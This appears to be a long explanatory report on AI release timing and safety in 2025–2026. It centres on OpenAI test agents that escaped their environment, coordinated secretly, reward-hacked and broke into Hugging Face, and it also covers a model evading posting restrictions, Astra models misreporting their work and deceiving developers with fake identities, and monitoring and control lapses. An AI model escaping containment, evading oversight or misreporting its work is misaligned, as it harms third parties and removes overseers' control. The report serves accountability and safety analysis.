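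Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger. He had campaigned against it inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Dean's support. His stated reason was unrelated to the release date, so his resignation is not evidence about deadlines. He also told Axios that Hassabis was not consistently present in the lab, and other staff made similar complaints to Nolan. Google replied that Hassabis was present and worked both London and California hours.

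### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had drawn the opposite complaint a year earlier, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. The company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published a card a week later.

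When the card did appear, critics found it short on detail. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, noted that it lacked important results, such as details of red-teaming. He said this suggested that Google "hadn’t finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". Fortune also quoted his more innocent explanation, that Google might have finished its tests but was withholding the results until the model left its "preview" stage.

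Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, fits the second explanation, since it said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. But the update came weeks after the complaints, so it doesn't prove that Google had this policy at the launch. Such a policy also means the public uses a model before outsiders can read the evidence on its safety, which is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul. Google was late with its reporting, but it remains unclear whether it was also late with its testing.

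Google's paperwork was more prompt in July 2026. Its announcement of 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite referred readers to a model card for each.

### Caution or poor planning

Google had good reason to doubt the June date before Pichai gave it. In April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that the company's leaders were anxious about falling behind in coding tools. The Information, cited by Shao, reported that Google had by then also assembled a special team to improve coding, with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Four weeks later Pichai promised the model for June. That promise was poor planning, or at best optimism, because a team that is still changing its training data in the last days of June is unlikely to have been close to finishing in May.

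Once it had promised a release date, Google could either release a model that missed its own goals or publicly miss the date. It chose to miss the date, accepting the embarrassment, a fall in Alphabet's shares and the probable waste of a lot of computing power. 鲍 reports in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the cost of a single training run for a frontier model at up to $400 million. Google's choice shows that a company can postpone a release even after its chief executive has announced the date.

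Google was also in a better position to wait than most of its rivals. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without the best model. A lab that depends on its next model to raise money might have released 3.5 Pro rather than wait.

Google delayed the model to protect its commercial quality. Its staff blamed the delay on coding ability, and none of them mentioned a dangerous capability or a failed safety test. OpenAI, by contrast, later held back launches over safety. Google told Reuters in July that it was "productively engaged" with the US government, so official testing may also have taken some of the time. The extra months gave Google's safety staff more time with the model, but the public never used it, so anything they found made little difference outside the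 company.

Google then moved quickly on Gemini 4. It first released Argon outside the company 71 days after announcing that pre-training had begun, though it may have started the run well before the announcement. That release was restricted, which gave Google another two weeks for testing before the public launch. Mills reported that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. The short interval is a reason to ask how long the safety tests lasted, but it doesn't show that Google cut them.

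Staff disagreed about whether the new model had solved the old problem. Google said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that it did less well when employees used it for real tasks, and one cited front-end design, which determines how a website or app looks and responds, as a weak area. Two said the model seemed to suffer from "benchmaxxing", where engineers pursue high test scores at the expense of a useful product. Google called the claims of poor performance inaccurate. An employee familiar with the model's development said Google had tested it rigorously and staff broadly agreed it was at the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026), another Chinese account of the Bloomberg report.

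As with Llama 4, tuning for benchmarks would not have saved any time, and nobody quoted in these accounts alleged that Google trained Gemini 4 on test questions. But if the critics are right, Google's customers waited from June to October for a flagship that still had some of the coding weakness that had caused 3.5 Pro to fail.

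## OpenAI's 2026 agent breach and staff claims that haste contributed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The breach happened during a safety test of the models' hacking ability, before any release. Current and former staff blamed pressure to ship products for a lack of attention to safety and security. In October the man who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and publicly made a similar argument.

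### The breach and how it came to light

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. OpenAI ran it with agents, copies of a model that each work on a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had left some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do.

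Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from that company's timeline, as summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
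| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, and staff began to stop the test |
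| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

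Hugging Face found the intrusion first and stopped it. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own network. That activity was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but while investigating it, the staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and realised that the two companies might be dealing with the same attacker.

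OpenAI therefore discovered one break-in because it was investigating another. It might have found out soon anyway, since Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. But OpenAI didn't discover that the agents were its own until nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate and noted that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have had more serious consequences.

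### The warnings before 11 July

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and using the internet without permission. On 27 June the security tool's alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, where they found agents using the same kind of channel. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their activity overloaded an internal service and it failed.

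OpenAI responded more strongly after the failure, taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and blocking the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, two days after opening the incident. But the leaders in charge did not realise that agents meant to work separately had been cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it six weeks earlier. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and communicate.

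Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the May and June sightings. OpenAI accepted much of the criticism, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Haste can affect decisions like these, because stopping a test delays research immediately, while letting it run may cause no harm. On-call staff who expect complaints about a delay have a reason to assume that an ambiguous alert is harmless. But the staff in this case may also have wrongly thought that the agents could do no harm outside the test. OpenAI's technical report records the advice given on 27 June but not the reasons for it.

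### What the official investigations covered

OpenAI's explanation begins with the models' reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a method the testers did not intend. The models rarely gave up, even though some of the tasks may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through their unauthorised channel were among those 198. Some agents also adopted goals from messages that other agents had left.

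Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed the systems around them when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI attributed this partly to faults in its training tasks, which it said were hard to eliminate in runs that large. It did not mention a shortage of time, though more checking would presumably have caught some of the faults, and a hurried team might have skipped it.

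The company also blamed its safeguards and its response to warnings. It had not extended the protections on its public products to all of its internal tests. One such protection was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It has since required such monitoring wherever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system of automated reviewers and human responders.

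OpenAI's list of causes does not include a launch date, a deadline or overwork, and the company described the testing as routine. That is some evidence against a rush, but OpenAI chose what to include, and it was still reviewing the process and working practices behind its response when it published the report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticized the report for giving essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees, which readers would need to understand why someone let the test continue.

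METR's investigation could not establish whether haste contributed to the breach. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but they had agreed to examine only the agents' conduct. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training. None of METR's main findings concerns schedules, but given that scope, this is not evidence for or against haste.

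METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models for the experiments, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admitted that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure in July, METR had called for AI companies to record such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent study, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. These studies would mainly aim to find out what motivated the models and how training and deployment produced those motives. They could also examine the conditions in which staff worked, but only if investigators chose to include them.

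### What staff told WIRED

The claim about haste comes from WIRED's August 2026 article *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, in which current and former staff said that pressure to ship products left too little attention for safety and security. Their claim is about priorities across the company and does not depend on a fixed launch date like the one for GPT-4o.

At first sight, haste does not explain the breach well, because the model that did most of the damage was not a future product, so nobody had to finish testing it before a launch. Pressure to ship could only have contributed indirectly, by drawing people, computing power and managers' attention away from the systems used for research and towards products.

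OpenAI's own account contains some evidence of that indirect effect. Its public products had filters against dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds and, in some cases, a second model that reviewed risky actions. The research tests had less protection, and OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically focused on staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI protected the systems people used every day better than its experiments, as we would expect if the staff's complaint were right.

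The same pattern could have arisen without any pressure to ship. Even with plenty of time, a company may sensibly put its best protections where millions of people use a model, and assume that an isolated test is safe. Staff who spoke in August also knew how badly that assumption had failed, and after an accident people can easily remember their earlier worries as clearer than they were. Their testimony is good evidence that people inside OpenAI felt rushed, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have stopped the agents if it had moved more slowly.

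### Whether OpenAI's policy required more

Some critics made a more specific accusation that is easier to check against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires several protections once a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-5.6 had. One of them covers heavy internal use, where the model might deceive its developers or work against their intentions. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that experts doubted OpenAI had properly put this protection in place.

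The dispute began in February 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of omitting the same safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the models in July plainly had this ability, since they had operated on their own for days.

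This is a strong objection to OpenAI's position after the breach. Whether OpenAI broke its policy before then depends on what it knew about the models' independence when the tests began, and on whether a short-lived research prototype counted as a model in heavy internal use. If the policy applied, OpenAI skipped a step in its own process. A shortcut is mainly a skipped step, but it must also help to meet a deadline, and the critics did not identify one.

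Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the research model had reached the higher Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. Whether the model reached the threshold is debatable, because the wording refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether those the agents had used would qualify.

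### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and had been at the company for three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he led the safety reports for twelve launches. He gave his reasons for leaving in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, and a week later repeated to NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

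Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and wrote that they tried to make good choices, but he objected to the conditions in which they made them. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take the care he thinks necessary. On this view, a new rule would not help much, because staff would have to apply it in the same hurry.

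The complaint about pace is easy to believe, given that OpenAI published five sets of safety documents in 75 days that autumn. The people who test and document each launch are often also the people who would investigate a strange result from the last one. When the next launch is always close, they can end up postponing indefinitely any problem that does not block it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson on iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages. He called it "trial and error" and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures". The company looks for problems and strengthens its guardrails in response, so some problems have to occur first. He also warned that the failures were getting bigger as the models became more powerful, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

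Suppose, using invented numbers, that each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure. Over twelve launches, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the company learned enough from its mistakes to halve the number of failures, but more capable models made each failure ten times as harmful, the expected harm would still rise fivefold. A record of steady improvement would therefore not reassure Robinson unless OpenAI reduced failures faster than its models' power to do damage increased.

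He looked to nuclear power plants for a better method. Their operators plan slowly and carefully and rely on several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. AI companies don't know how to work like this, he wrote, "but other people do". He wanted to prevent failures like the one on 27 June, when the on-call staff misjudged an alert and no other safeguard stopped the agents for another week.

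Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, meaning an attack that defeats one is no more likely to defeat the others. On 19 July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool, along with hundreds of other stored secrets. An attacker with those credentials may be able to weaken monitoring as well as bypass access controls. OpenAI drew the same lesson about independence in its technical report and promised overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

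Robinson is a valuable witness because he gave his name and had seen many launches from the inside. From his work on safety reports, he would have known a lot about how much time the teams had, but less about why responders made particular decisions in June and July. The passages that news reports quoted from his essay do not name a test that OpenAI dropped. He cited the breach as an example of what trial and error leads to, which is a broader claim than saying a deadline caused it.

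### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI had set out its side of the argument eleven weeks earlier in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of staff. The model did things that the company's tests had not predicted. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting around the restrictions meant to enforce this, where earlier models had given up, and published the results on a public website.

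OpenAI withdrew the model and built new tests from its failures. It then trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that followed whole sequences of actions and could pause the work. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

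OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, because test conditions never quite match real use. A company that waited for complete tests would never release a model, and its judgment could still be wrong. It learns more by giving a few people access, watching closely and withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 supports the first half of this argument, since the planned checks missed a fault that became obvious within two days of the update's release.

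The second half depends on close monitoring. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The long-running model had been monitored, and its mistakes were small enough to correct. In the ExploitGym tests, the chain-of-thought monitors were off and the agents went on for days. By OpenAI's own reasoning, those tests did not meet the conditions for safe trial and error. The breach is good reason to doubt that a company under pressure will keep monitoring in place everywhere, though it is a poor argument against closely monitored deployment itself.

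OpenAI employees defended withdrawing the long-running model as a good sign. One pointed out that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz accepted that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each new fault as it appears, he wrote, they are "sitting on a time bomb". The retrained model had improved on the faults OpenAI had seen, but that alone does not show whether OpenAI removed their cause.

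Iterative deployment also requires that early failures be small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators thought it might be the last such warning, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence. If more capable agents could hide a similar attack or do lasting damage with it, OpenAI would not learn from it in time. This is the strongest reason for Robinson's view, though it depends on a prediction about future models.

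In response to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The response addressed several of the weaknesses behind the breach, but not Robinson's complaint about going from launch to launch. OpenAI had, however, already delayed work and launches over safety by then.

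The two sides are closer on methods than the exchange suggests. Five days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would become "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection from research to release.

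OpenAI warned that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. This is a fair objection to copying the nuclear industry's detailed predictions of what can fail, but a weaker one to copying its backups. OpenAI could have had a monitor running, and a rule that staff must stop a test when they cannot explain an alert, without foreseeing how its agents would escape. It introduced both after the breach, and responders must now normally pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

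### Would more time have prevented the breach?

Some of the missing precautions would have taken very little time. The team that saw the unauthorised messages in May could have told the people responsible for security within an afternoon, if it had recognised that the messages were important and known whom to tell. Stopping the test on 27 June would also have been quick, though it would have delayed the results. Both failures resulted mainly from inattention and unclear responsibility. Overwork makes such failures more likely, but they also occur in organisations with no launches to prepare.

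Clearer instructions to the models might have helped and would have taken little effort. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The company had good reason to leave off filters that block hacking, because they would have interfered with measuring the models' hacking skill. But telling a model to leave other companies alone need not hide its skill at attacking the assigned target. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents had received such an instruction.

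Chain-of-thought monitoring costs money because a second model has to read an enormous amount of text. OpenAI has since committed much more computing power to it. The company calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the version it had in early July might have performed worse. An alert would also have helped only if responders had acted on it, and they had not acted on the alert on 27 June.

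Isolating the tests better would have taken time. OpenAI wrote that its later safety work required substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, it was still restoring some research work under the new controls. If it had made comparable changes after the outage on 4 July, the agents would not have been running on 8 July. The decision to resume on 7 July is therefore the most likely point at which haste contributed. Even a one-week pause to find out what the agents had been doing might have brought the May sighting to the right people's attention.

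That judgement depends on a guess about why OpenAI resumed so quickly. It may have wanted the results soon, or its staff may have believed they had fixed the problem. To show that haste caused the breach, an investigator would have to establish that a less hurried OpenAI would have decided differently, and that the different decision would have stopped the agents. A long pause plausibly would have stopped them. Showing that OpenAI would have decided differently would require internal evidence, such as the messages in which staff decided to continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July, any requests for more monitoring that managers refused, and the other work the responders had to do that week.

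Axios reported that, in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. This suggests a cause common to the industry, which could be the difficulty of containing such capable models or the race that all three companies are in. Comparing labs can't easily separate these explanations, because every lab with similar models also has rivals.

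The available evidence firmly establishes that OpenAI failed to pay attention to its research systems, and pressure to ship is a plausible reason for part of that failure. Documents that could settle whether it contributed may still come out. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states asked the company to preserve its internal records.

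## Launches that OpenAI postponed or cancelled over safety

In July 2025, three months after reports that OpenAI had given testers only days with o3, the company postponed another launch to allow more time for safety tests. In 2026 it delayed one flagship model by several weeks and cancelled the next. These decisions suggest that launch dates do not always take priority over safety testing at OpenAI.

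### The open-weight model of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run on their own machines. The company had already moved the launch from early summer to mid-July. A few days before the mid-July date, Altman said OpenAI needed more time to test the model and review "high-risk areas", and he did not set a new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

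Altman explained the delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He did not cite a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days that spring, but it could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had downloaded, so it made sense to test this one for longer.

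OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss, in two sizes, on 5 August 2025, about three weeks after the release date it had abandoned. It reported that its staff had trained a copy of the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that even this copy stayed below the High threshold.

The delay may also have a commercial explanation. Hours before Altman announced it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K2, a very large model that reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on complex tasks. OpenAI may have wanted to improve its own model before people compared the two. Aidan Clark, who led the project, called the OpenAI model's abilities "phenomenal" but wanted a model "we’re proud of along every axis", which could cover more than safety. However, when DeepSeek embarrassed OpenAI six months earlier, Altman moved releases forward rather than delaying them.

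### Two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own posts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| After 20 July | OpenAI restricted its research runs, then paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | It disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
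| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It concluded that Astra did reach the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions |
| 25 September | It announced another pause in training |
| 28 September | It confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | It released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The Hugging Face breach caused the first slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training. During the pause, engineers hardened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and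 extended monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. No threshold in the Preparedness Framework had triggered the pause.

On 7 August, OpenAI's own evaluations suggested that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable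 safeguards. OpenAI confined Astra to research systems that met its strictest security rules, which left many projects waiting for engineers to move them. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter security and safety requirements. It restarted the run on 28 August, 39 days after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

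On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

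GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, but only a small group of testers received its most advanced hacking abilities. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the launch was delayed by "a certain number of weeks" because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time to make the model safe. The breach and the framework therefore both contributed to the delay, though OpenAI did not say how many weeks each added.

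OpenAI did not say in its posts who ordered the pauses, though its leaders have the final say on releases. Altman supported the slowdown in public, saying "I think it is a good time to slow down" in remarks collected by Mowshowitz. He also told an interviewer that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the new model behind ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness. But it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task or for how it told users about its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model had done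 worse than GPT-6 Astra on evaluations of both, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Jain did not mention a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The model failed tests of honesty and obedience. After its trouble with sycophancy in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and in this case it did. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to launch it as well, which must have made the decision easier.

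The announcement came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected claims that the announcement was a publicity stunt but doubted them, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

However, OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it did not have to repeat the pre-training. If the rest of GPT-6.1's training took about a week, as commentary on LessWrong claimed, the company lost its October launch but not much computing power. It also went on to sell other models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

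GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation. According to Mowshowitz's review of the system card, OpenAI reported that the new model and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. Outsiders can't test the two models against each other to find out, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

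### How much the delays prove

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI first paused its training only after a humiliating public breach. Joshua Saxe, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, saw OpenAI as "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", since no company wants models that hack their way out of its systems. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that OpenAI had little choice, but gave it some credit. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive, arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

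OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its spokesperson later said that everything had stopped after Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The two-week pause is good evidence that a serious accident can override OpenAI's schedule, but weaker evidence that a bad test result can.

The other delays are better evidence on that point. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model a year before the breach. The finding of 7 August came from evaluations of a model that had played no part in the attack. GPT-6.1 Astra failed an internal test. However, OpenAI cancelled Astra three days after disclosing new misconduct by its agents on US government websites, so its managers had fresh reasons to be careful.

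The delays were also short. Altman told customers in August that OpenAI still expected to release "great new models soon" and that the slowdown would affect later ones. But a few weeks can be enough time to fix a problem, as was later the case with GPT-6.2's biological safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period. She considered OpenAI's pause a good sign.

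OpenAI may still have released GPT-6 Astra too early by Toner's standard. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, less than four weeks after OpenAI had called it its most aligned model to date. Jackson reported that it created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even so, OpenAI's extra weeks of work had not removed the kind of behaviour that worried people most after the breach.

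OpenAI could expect to lose customers by waiting, at least to Anthropic, which undercuts the objection that slowing down was easy because its rivals were slowing down too. In February Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe". On 14 August it said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, within a few hours of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, but because of its coding rather than safety.

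OpenAI also gave up money by withholding Astra's best hacking abilities from most customers, even though it regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when product delays are especially unwelcome. OpenAI gave no total for the cost of its new security work. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

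On the favourable reading, OpenAI accepted these losses because of a rule it had written in advance. The framework dates from 2023, long before anyone knew which model would reach the Critical level or what rivals would be doing at the time. A promise made under those conditions is worth more than a decision to be careful after an accident. The framework probably changed what happened to Astra in August, when OpenAI stopped work that did not meet the new security requirements.

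But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had reached the threshold and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. It can also change the rule. When it revised the framework in April 2025, some experts praised the clearer risk categories, while Adler complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use (Fortune (2025)). In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions.

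### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. After the Hugging Face breach, the leading AI companies backed a public letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asked countries to coordinate the speed of development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and said labs urgently needed tools for such coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman supported him.

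A joint slowdown would ease the race between labs that Adler described in 2025, but it would carry legal risks because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Altman's support for Amodei had already helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit by late September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The companies also could not count on the US government to impose a slowdown. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

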